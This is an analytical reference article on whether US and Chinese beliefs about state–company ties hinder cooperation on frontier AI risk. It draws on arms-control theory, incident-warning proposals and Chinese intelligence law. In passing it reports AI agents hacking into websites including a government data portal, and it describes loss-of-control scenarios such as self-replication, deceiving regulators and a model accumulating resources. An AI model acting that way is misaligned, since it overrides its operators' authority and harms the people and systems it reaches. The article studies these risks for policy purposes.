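# How perceived government–industry ties affect US–China cooperation on frontier AI risk

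## The actors, the forms of cooperation and the meaning of "ties"

The United States and China lead the world in building artificial intelligence, and officials in each country tend to regard the other's leading AI companies as instruments of the state. It is unclear whether that belief makes the two governments less willing to cooperate on the risks of the most capable AI systems, or how it affects joint technical work. At a 2026 meeting in Singapore, a Chinese think tank asked the American company Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and US officials interpreted the request as coming from the Chinese government.

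### Developers, public bodies and two kinds of talks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds them. The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta and xAI close behind. China's field is less concentrated. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI all train large models, and Moonshot's July 2026 system reportedly rivals some of the best American ones (The Business Times, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, matters here mainly for its safety work. Singer (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the lab has built its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results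 similar to his company's.

Several parts of the US government deal with these companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has handled much of the AI diplomacy with China. The Commerce Department runs export controls, including the Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, buys AI systems for the armed forces, and the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them in intelligence work.

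In China, the foreign ministry conducts the diplomacy, the Ministry of Commerce oversees export controls, the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services for the public, and the standards committee TC260 writes technical safety standards. The Communist Party sets the direction for all of them. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents the country in international AI safety exchanges. It is a network of institutions, whereas CAISI is a US government office. An American official who wants to compare test methods therefore has no exact counterpart and must judge how far the network speaks for the state.

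Official talks, or track one, are between representatives who can commit their governments. Unofficial talks, or track two, bring together scholars, former officials, scientists or company staff who do not formally speak for a government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, are track two. One of these meetings, in Beijing, produced a statement that drew "red lines" at AI systems that copy themselves without permission or deceive regulators (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*).

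Companies also make their own commitments. China did not join the intergovernmental statement at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but Zhipu AI signed the company pledges there. A foreign observer could take this as a sign that Zhipu decides for itself or that Beijing is using the company to stay involved, and the signature is consistent with either.

### Why rivals might manage these risks together

The frontier AI risks that matter most between the two countries are cyberattack, biological misuse and loss of control. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers anywhere, because banks and public services in different countries run much of the same software. Singer notes that recent models, including Mythos, found vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers people far from the country that built the model.

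Loss of control means an AI system acts outside the authority its operators gave it, in ways they cannot readily stop. This has already happened on a small scale. In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents, programs that carry out online tasks on their own, had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

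Rivals have managed such dangers together before. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sort the precedents by motive:

- No state can contain some risks alone, which is why Washington and Beijing agreed to act jointly against money laundering through cryptocurrency.
- A leader may gain from making its rival safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation.
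- Rivals may want to make each other's behaviour more predictable, as with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory.
- Some projects cost more than one state wants to pay, such as the International Space Station.

The permissive action link is the most instructive of these for AI. It was simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a technique to stop an AI system from replicating itself could be shared in the same way, because it would lower the risk for everyone without exposing anything sensitive. Whether many AI safety techniques are like that is a contested technical question.

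Both governments say they are interested in cooperating. In November 2026, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent spoke of guarding against shared risks and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

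There is some evidence that the overlap extends beyond summit statements. Siddiqui and colleagues coded 44 government and company documents from both countries, in the original languages, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, before President Trump rescinded the Biden executive order that supplied much of the American material. They also emphasize agreement on transparency and reliability, which each country can pursue at home.

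Sceptics answer that cooperation is a security risk because the rival may learn more than it shares. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that supports cooperation, argued before the September 2026 summit that talks require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. If so, a government could deeply distrust the other side's companies and still find a deal worthwhile, provided the deal did not rely on those companies' word.

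### Six channels between a state and a company

Government–industry ties are the links through which a state can direct, fund, use or learn from a company. They run through six channels, and how close the ties are in one channel is weak evidence of how close they are in the others.

**Law** gives a state powers that do not require a company's consent. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. About two weeks later a Commerce Department letter let the company release Mythos 5 to some approved users, as CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported.

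**Ownership** gives a state a shareholder's rights. In 2021 a company owned by Chinese state bodies bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance and gained a seat on the subsidiary's board. Because such a small stake can come with a board seat, the percentage alone is a poor measure of control.

**Contracts** let a state pay for a company's products and bargain over their use. During contract renewal talks in early 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop clauses that restricted use of its models, and Anthropic declined, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai.

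**Personnel** carry knowledge and loyalties from one employer to the next. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, previously held senior posts at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, according to her biography in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

**Supervision** is routine oversight through which officials learn what a company is doing. Chinese companies, for example, file details of certain recommendation algorithms in a state registry.

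**Informal pressure** works through calls, meetings and hints, and is the hardest channel to see from outside. Before the June directive, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Anthropic's model with senior officials after Amazon researchers got the model to reveal restricted information about cyberattacks. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) could not establish whether Amazon ran the tests at the White House's request or on its own initiative. An analyst in Beijing would have less evidence than these American reporters, who had sources on both sides.

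A company can also work closely with the government while in conflict with it, so neither yes nor no is an accurate answer to whether Anthropic is "close to the government". After the contract dispute, the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time an American company had been given that label, and the two sides went to court. Anthropic engineers nonetheless reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

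### Actual ties, perceived ties and the response

Perceived ties are how close people in one country believe the other country's government and AI industry to be, whether or not they are right. Wu Xinbo, who directs Fudan's Center for American Studies, told reporters that Chinese concern about Anthropic is part of a wider anxiety about US AI companies, which can collect customer data and share it with the government or the military. Americans suspicious of Chinese companies usually cite China's policy of military-civil fusion, which makes civilian technology and companies available to the armed forces and military resources available to the civilian sector.

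A public quarrel with its own government does not necessarily change how a company is perceived abroad, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon evidently did not clear it of suspicion in China. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes how Chinese outlets covered the quarrel with open schadenfreude. Months later, officials in Beijing were still worried that models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons. However, the commentators and the officials are different people, and the officials may be worried more about what the models can do than about whom the company obeys.

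A government's belief about such ties is separate from what it does about that belief, and its actions can easily be attributed to the belief when they have another cause. The Business Times reported that Beijing was considering sanctions on American AI companies, or adding them to a restricted-entity list. Officials were preparing these steps in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, which makes them retaliation in a trade dispute. They would make sense even if Beijing believed Anthropic to be wholly independent.

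### The ladder of cooperation

Cooperation can ask very little of a government or a great deal. The rungs below run from the least to the most demanding.

| Rung | What the two sides do | What each has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views | Explain which risks worry them and how they regulate | Priorities, and gaps in domestic rules |
| Incident warnings | Alert each other to a serious accident, theft or loss of control | That something went wrong, whose system it was, and some of what it can do |
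| Shared test methods | Compare ways of checking models for dangerous abilities | Test procedures, and by implication what the tests miss |
| Joint research | Work on one safety problem with common people, data or code | Know-how, and some access to researchers and infrastructure |
| Verified limits | Accept a restriction and let the other side check it | Evidence about chips, data centres or training runs |

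Bucknall and colleagues similarly distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue common goals separately, from collaboration, in which they pursue them jointly. The joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes was an example of collaboration. The official US–China agenda in late 2026 covered only the first three rungs.

Warning the other government about an AI incident can be riskier than its low place on the ladder suggests, because it means admitting that something went wrong. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Proposals differ on which incidents to cover.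 Writers at Lawfare imagined in 2024 an American military drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and a civilian lab in a third country whose model starts to accumulate resources on stock markets. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* adds theft by non-state actors of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It argues that existing lines such as the Beijing–Washington hotline fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience.

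Suppose an American company's AI agents accidentally break into a Chinese power grid. Washington would have to learn of it from the company and then convince Beijing that nobody ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The closer Beijing believes the company is to Washington, the more a truthful warning will look like a cover story.

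The difficulty with sharing test methods is deciding how much to share. Singer suggests that the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. He would withhold the prompts that draw out sensitive data, and specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also wants the US government to work closely with frontier developers so that officials do not give away secrets by mistake. This is sensible advice, but it makes the companies part of the official process, as a suspicious counterpart already assumes they are.

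Joint research exposes more, because research that improves safety can also improve performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it both safer and more useful. They also warn that a partner could plant a backdoor in software the two sides build together.

Verified limits are the highest level of cooperation because a promise alone is not enough. After the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contained the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted, or a way to check it. Checks can work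 with limited access. Under Open Skies, the country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before the flight to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors, or could supply its own aircraft.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can show how a belief about companies might change a government's choices, but not that it did. Laws and procurement records document ties, but they omit secret ones, and foreign officials may never have read them. Public statements show what officials want others to think they believe. Surveys are better evidence of belief, and a survey experiment can vary one fact at random to see whether answers change, though most respondents will never take part in negotiations. Counts of joint papers measure only academic cooperation. Technical studies identify work that rivals could share safely, but not whether they would agree to share it. Official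 talks are closest to the outcome of interest, but there have been few, and much of what happens in them stays private. There is also no second pair of AI powers with the same rivalry but looser government–industry ties to compare with the United States and China. Export controls, tariffs and Taiwan could each explain a refusal to cooperate that looks like distrust of companies. The causation may also run the other way, since an official who already opposes cooperation has a reason to describe the other side's companies as arms of the state.

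## Theory: why a rival's view of state–company ties could hinder or help cooperation

Most of the relevant theory comes from arms control scholars, who study how rivals manage to limit weapons that neither will give up alone. They write mainly about governments and hardware, so applying their ideas to AI companies requires further inference, sometimes a lot of it. Their arguments suggest that close ties between a government and a company can make the company's work look like a military programme, but can also give the government the power to keep its word.

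### When civilian and military uses look alike

Nearly every technology is dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, yet states have agreed to limit many weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) attributes the success or failure of efforts to limit weapons to two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions are developed and deployed in the same way, and how quickly a state can convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

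If the uses are hard to tell apart, a state has to look more closely to catch a cheat. If the technology is everywhere, a closer look gives away more. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check that it builds no armed drones also learns how the country makes its other military drones, and perhaps how its commercial ones are powered. The two properties give four combinations:

| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
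|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects (long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreements with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) |
| Many uses | Agreements with limited inspections or none (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, satellites after 1970, drones after 2006) |

Vaynman and Volpe checked this against 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. They rate the evidence as strongly supportive in 23 episodes and contrary in none. Of the five episodes in the dead zone, only biological weapons produced an agreement, and it has no verification protocol. However, they defined the categories, graded the technologies and judged the outcomes themselves, so their archival cases are more persuasive than the count of supportive episodes.

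In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could tell the two apart from a distance. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

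In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, by contrast, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle among the banned systems, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civilian and refused, but they struggled to find a way to prove that it was civilian. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that inspections would expose too much about American military and civilian space systems.

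The space shuttle is a useful precedent for frontier AI. It could worry Soviet officials even if they thought it was civilian, as long as they believed the US government could quickly turn it into a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe do not discuss who controls a company, but government–industry ties would matter in their theory because they affect how quickly a government can convert civilian technology to military use. If Beijing believes that the Pentagon can get any American model within days, it has little reason to treat a civilian model as civilian. Loosening the ties would solve only part of the problem, because the same model can serve a hospital or a cyber command no matter who owns it.

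Ties also affect how willing a state is to accept inspections. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments guard military secrets more closely than commercial ones, and the history of chemical weapons fits this. The chemical industry supplies much of the economy, but armed forces kept chemical weapons in specialised units. States accepted intrusive inspections in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention after companies had pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets. By the same logic, a government should find it easier to admit foreign inspectors to a developer that works only for civilian customers than to one whose engineers work inside an intelligence agency.

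Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and efforts to control it to meet "insurmountable challenges". That forecast deserves some caution because their cases are weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They deliberately left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors and communications, and AI as they describe it is largely a technology of that kind. Their forecast also concerns limits on military AI, which belong at the top of the ladder of cooperation, rather than incident warnings or shared test methods.

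For technologies in the dead zone, they recommend rules on behaviour rather than limits on possession. For example, two governments could promise not to use AI agents against each other's power grids. Neither would need to inspect the other's companies, but they would discover a violation only after the damage was done.

### Enough transparency to verify, too much to be safe

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) presents a bargaining model of the tension between checking for cheating and exposing the monitored state. One state might secretly arm, and the other wants to know whether it has. An agreement must provide enough access that the other state would probably detect cheating, but not so much that the monitored state becomes much easier to attack or coerce. When no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides arm, even though both would have been better off with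 a deal.

For a deal without inspections, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both states the cost of arming or conflict. In any one period, λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. W is what the cheating state can expect from a conflict once it is armed, V is what it receives if the deal collapses, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight that both states put on the future. The left side is the reward a cheating state stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. The deal holds if this expected loss is at least as large as the temptation to cheat, which is the right side.

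Inspections raise τ and so strengthen the deal. But inspectors can also recruit sources or note targets, which may improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war and lead the monitored state to prefer no deal.

The model does not include company ties, but they would affect k and τ. A government that can quietly order a commercial developer to do military work needs fewer resources to cheat, so k is lower. The developer's ordinary business helps hide that work, so τ is lower too. Both changes make the condition harder to meet. A rival that merely believes such an arrangement exists will ask for more access to compensate, which would expose the company's trade secrets as well as the state's military secrets.

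Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. These arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not rely on limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreements of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count.

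Iraq is the case closest to the subject of company ties, because the damaging belief concerned weapons inspectors' links to a hostile government. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. An American company that offered to test a Chinese model for dangerous abilities could expect the same suspicion, as could a Chinese laboratory that offered to test an American model.

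Coe and Vaynman's model also supports the Center for American Progress's point that a deal does not require trust, because good enough monitoring can replace it. Perceived ties would then matter mainly by making that monitoring more difficult. This argument is persuasive for verified limits but less useful for an exchange of views or a joint research project, where there may be no violation to detect and the worry is what the other side learns.

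### From blurred firms to a spiral of defensive measures

Arms control theory assumes that states suspect each other. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022), in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, apply the idea of a security dilemma to companies to explain how suspicion of them grew. In a security dilemma, one state's effort to protect itself makes others feel less safe, and their response leaves the first state less safe than before, as in the classic example of an arms race.

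They call China's current economic model party-state capitalism. Under the older state capitalism, the government owned and financed companies mainly to promote economic growth. Since about 2010, the Party has put political control and risk management ahead of rapid growth. It has extended its authority inside firms, including private ones, through corporate governance and state-led investment, and has set political "red lines" for business people. Foreigners find it hard to distinguish companies from the state.

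Pearson and colleagues attribute the change largely to fear, including fear of American companies. In 2013 and 2014, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA had broken into the servers of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. A member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering complained that the American firm Cisco supplied nearly 80% of China's backbone network equipment, which made surveillance convenient. Beijing responded with a new cyberspace commission and a series of security laws, some of which oblige companies to help the state. Other governments took these measures as evidence that Chinese companies were security assets of the Party.

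The United States and other wealthy countries then screened Chinese investment more strictly and restricted leading Chinese firms. Beijing pushed harder for self-reliance and brought its companies even closer to the state. Each side's actions gave the other better grounds for its original belief. Accurate beliefs can drive this kind of spiral as easily as mistaken ones, and Pearson and colleagues accept that foreign governments were sometimes right about Chinese firms.

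Pearson and colleagues consider two other explanations for the conflict. One is that American companies lobbied for protection from Chinese competitors. The evidence is against this, since US business groups mostly opposed cutting economic links, and the head of the semiconductor industry's association warned that losing the Chinese market would be "disastrous". The other is the realist view that a dominant power will try to contain a rising one whatever its companies are like. Pearson and colleagues reply that realism does not predict a conflict centred on trade, investment and firms. This reply is weaker, because a realist can answer that military power now comes from chips and software.

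The main limitation for AI safety is that the backlash they document consists of investment reviews, export controls and exclusions from markets. A government can block a company's purchases and still want a warning when that company's model escapes control. Their closest example to joint technical work is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that scrutinised scientific exchanges as a possible channel for espionage. Andrew Lelling, then US attorney for Massachusetts, said that if you collaborate with any Chinese university or business, "you are giving that technology to the Chinese government". On that view, no Chinese partner is independent enough of the government to work with. The department ended the programme in February 2022 with few results, after cases of overreach and racial profiling.

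### Why a government with little control is a poor partner

Close ties can also help cooperation by giving a government the means to keep its promises, which makes them more credible. An agreement between governments on frontier AI would mostly bind companies, because companies train the models. Suppose Washington and Beijing each promise that no model able to disable a power grid will go on sale until officials have tested it. If a government cannot delay a release, its promise is only a prediction of how its companies will behave, and the other side should expect little more from those companies than it did before the promise.

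In a 2019 remark quoted by Pearson and colleagues, Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, said that the US government neither had nor wanted the authority to merge civilian and military institutions as China was trying to do. Ford meant to contrast free societies favorably with police states, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude from this that American companies might ignore any agreement the US government signs.

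The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. When officials restricted access to Anthropic's newest models that month, it was unclear who had the authority to decide on a release, and cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised. Beijing, by contrast, can steer its developers through data rules, model registration, public purchasing and the allocation of computing power.

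If this is right, a Chinese promise about Chinese companies should be more credible than an American promise about American ones. That complicates the argument, made by some in Washington, that Party control is a reason not to negotiate. But *The Cairo Review* argues that China's leading developers depend on talented researchers and room to experiment, so heavy-handed control could ruin what makes them valuable. Beijing may therefore hesitate to use some of its powers over successful companies.

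A serious objection to this whole argument is that a government that can order a company to stop can also order it to continue in secret. A company with some independence can refuse such an order, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on military use, and its staff can resign or talk to reporters. A rival would therefore ideally want the other government to be able to restrain its companies but not to enlist them in a deception.

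Some ties between a government and its companies may help cooperation while others make it riskier. A government can use law and supervision to enforce a safety rule. What a company learns from a foreign partner is more likely to reach the armed forces through military contracts, or through engineers who work inside intelligence agencies.

### A single national project

The closest possible tie would be a single state-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Advocates often compare this idea to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a project would leave no doubt that the government could ensure compliance with an agreement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the project include a unit to develop ways to verify international limits, such as controls built into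 AI chips, and to pursue common verification standards with other countries.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024), written for the research organisation Forethought, says that pooling the West's computing power in a single project might widen the American lead, which could let the US go slowly at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by speeding up, trying harder to steal the project's models, or blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. US leaders who had presented the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

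Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the net effect on racing is unclear. They tentatively oppose a single project because of the danger of concentrating so much power in one place, so their view would hold even if China did not react.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more confident that a race would be a mistake. They start by assuming that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but they argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end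 in war.

From this, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it is confident the other will also hold back, and it races only out of fear. Reassurance can therefore help, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it is useless because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Each government's beliefs about the other's companies then become central, since a secret project inside a commercial laboratory is exactly what each would fear.

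The conclusion depends on both governments accepting the premises. If leaders in either capital think they can win the race and keep the AI under control, racing may look better to them whatever the other side does, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons why leaders ought to see a trust dilemma, but whether leaders in Washington and Beijing do see one is an empirical question.

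The reaction may not require a formal national project. *The Cairo Review* considers outright nationalisation unlikely in either country without a crisis, but warns that each side takes the other's partial steps towards state control as signs of militarisation. Some American analysts already regard China's private developers as effectively nationalised. If such views guide policy, Washington could race against a Chinese national project that does not exist.

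### A worked example

A simple calculation helps to put the arguments for and against close ties together. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let a government value cooperation at

qB − pL

where q is the chance that the other side keeps the deal, B is the benefit if it does, p is the chance that shared knowledge reaches the rival's military, and L is the loss if that happens. Closer ties raise q, because the other government can control its companies, and they raise p, because the companies pass on what they learn. Set B at 10, and compare sensitive knowledge (L = 20) with fairly harmless knowledge (L = 5).

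| Ties between the rival's state and companies | q | p | Value if L = 20 | Value if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.3 | 0.05 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.15 | 3 | 5.25 |
| Fused | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1 | 6.5 |

Whether close ties hinder cooperation depends on what the two sides share. When the knowledge is sensitive, moderate ties are best, and fused ties make a deal worse than no deal. When it is fairly harmless, the most tightly controlled partner is the most attractive. With these numbers, fused ties are best when L is below about 8.6, moderate ties from there to 30, and loose ties above 30. Joint work on training methods might belong in the L = 20 column, and a technique that only stops a model from copying itself in the L = 5 column.

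A government bases its decision on its estimates of q and p, which may be wrong. When L is 20 and the ties are moderate, a government that believes they are fused values the deal at −1 and rejects it, though it is worth 3. If the ties are fused but the government believes they are loose, it accepts a deal that it expects to be worth 2 but is worth −1. Suspicion can therefore prevent both good and bad deals.

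An official might also assume that the rival's companies hand everything to the military (p = 0.5) without believing that the rival's government is any better able to control them (q = 0.6). The deal is then worth −4 when L is 20, but 3.5 when L is 5. Cooperation on harmless knowledge can therefore be worthwhile even to an official who distrusts the other side's companies.

Among other simplifications, the formula assigns a broken agreement a value of zero, though one may leave the honest side worse off than before. It also treats q and p as fixed, although inspections would tend to raise both, which is the tradeoff that Coe and Vaynman describe.

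### What would tell these theories apart

Rivalry alone could explain much of what the theories predict. A government that wants to stay ahead will refuse to share technology with its competitor whether or not it thinks the competitor's companies are independent of the state. The useful predictions are therefore those that rivalry alone could not explain.

| Argument | What should be observable | Would rivalry alone predict it? |
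|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military uses look alike (Vaynman and Volpe) | The same rivals limit some technologies and not others; rules on conduct come before limits on models | Not the difference between technologies |
| Transparency against security (Coe and Vaynman) | Talks stall over access; agreements cover what each side can check from outside | Partly, since rivals dislike inspectors anyway |
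| Backlash against blurred firms (Pearson and colleagues) | Restrictions follow changes in how a state treats its firms, and countries outside the contest adopt them too | American restrictions, but not those of other countries |
| Credible commitment | Negotiators ask who can bind the companies, and offer more once a law exists | No |
| Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) | Reassurance leads the other side to hold back | No, a rival would take advantage of it |

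The best evidence that something besides rivalry affects cooperation comes from June 1979, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II agreement on missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. Both negotiations involved the same governments and the same hostility, but different technology. This is only one comparison, however, and the weapons differed in more than how easy they were to identify.

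In 2016 the European Commission described Chinese firms' activities in Europe as a mutual benefit, and by 2019 it was writing of competition in its strategy paper. Europe is not competing with China to be the world's leading power, so Pearson and colleagues have some grounds for attributing this shift to the change in China's economic model. But many European countries are American allies, and Washington was organising partners against Chinese technology companies, which may also explain the shift. Officials in developing countries have been much less alarmed. W. Gyude Moore, a former Liberian minister, argued that African governments rely on Chinese infrastructure investment without seeing China as an existential threat. Perceived government–industry ties most plausibly increase a country's existing sense of threat and have little effect where there is none.

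Some causes of agreement have nothing to do with companies. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that two rivals must be open to a deal in principle before the details of enforcement matter. Vaynman's later work, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, finds that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. A US–China agreement soon after a change of leader would therefore be weak evidence that either side had come to trust the other's companies.

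A better test would hold the two governments constant and vary what they propose to share. If suspicion of companies is the obstacle, we would expect a government to reject projects that expose valuable know-how, accept those that expose little, and become more willing to cooperate when a neutral institute replaces the company. If it rejects even projects that expose little and involve no company, the obstacle is probably the rivalry itself.

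## Laws, contracts and procurement records: how close the ties are

Statutes, contracts, purchase notices and court files come closest to measuring government–industry ties, but they cover the two countries unevenly. Outsiders know about the Chinese military's dealings with AI companies mainly from its tenders. In the US, a lawsuit has put three months of emails between a frontier AI developer and the Pentagon into the court record.

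### Military-civil fusion and the National Intelligence Law

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology between civilian companies and the armed forces, a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he took charge of a new Party commission to run it. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe it as one of several policies meant to speed up the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). CSET has produced much of the quantitative research in this field.

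Much of China's military-civil fusion policy consists of inducements, such as tenders that private firms can enter, although its name suggests a merger that has already happened. A government that needs to offer inducements presumably could not already command those firms. The Pentagon has pursued a similar aim since 2015 through its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial technology companies.

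American suspicion is based more on the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. On a literal reading, DeepSeek would have to hand over an American partner's test results on request without telling anyone. Article 8, which gets less attention, requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations.

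Lawyers disagree about how far the Chinese state can compel companies to help it. In a 2018 declaration that Huawei gave to American regulators, two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law lets the state order a manufacturer to plant backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the wording of the law is irrelevant because a company cannot realistically refuse the Party by citing a statute. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center thinks foreigners put too much weight on Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which he reads as a general statement of duty rather than an unlimited power to demand data.

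Clarke and Daum disagree about the text, but both imply that repealing Article 7 would reassure nobody. American law also compels companies to help the state. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers to hand over data under a valid order even when they store it abroad, and the Defense Production Act lets the president direct private production for national defence. The larger difference between the two countries is that an American company can contest an order in court with some hope of winning.

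### State money, Party branches and limits on leaving

Ownership varies widely among China's AI developers. The hedge fund High-Flyer financed DeepSeek in its early years, while Zhipu took at least 1.8 billion yuan in March 2025 alone from investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. The central government had set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan that January. State money on this scale gives developers a reason to consult officials, though Chinese city governments often invest because they are competing with one another for jobs. The US government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

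The Party's constitution calls for a branch in any enterprise with at least three Party members, and the Company Law obliges firms to provide the conditions for its activities. Nearly every large Chinese developer therefore has one, so a branch is poor evidence about any particular company. A firm that does secret military work and a firm that makes only shopping assistants would both have one. Branches also differ in what they do. One may do little more than organise study sessions, while another's secretary may sit on the company's board.

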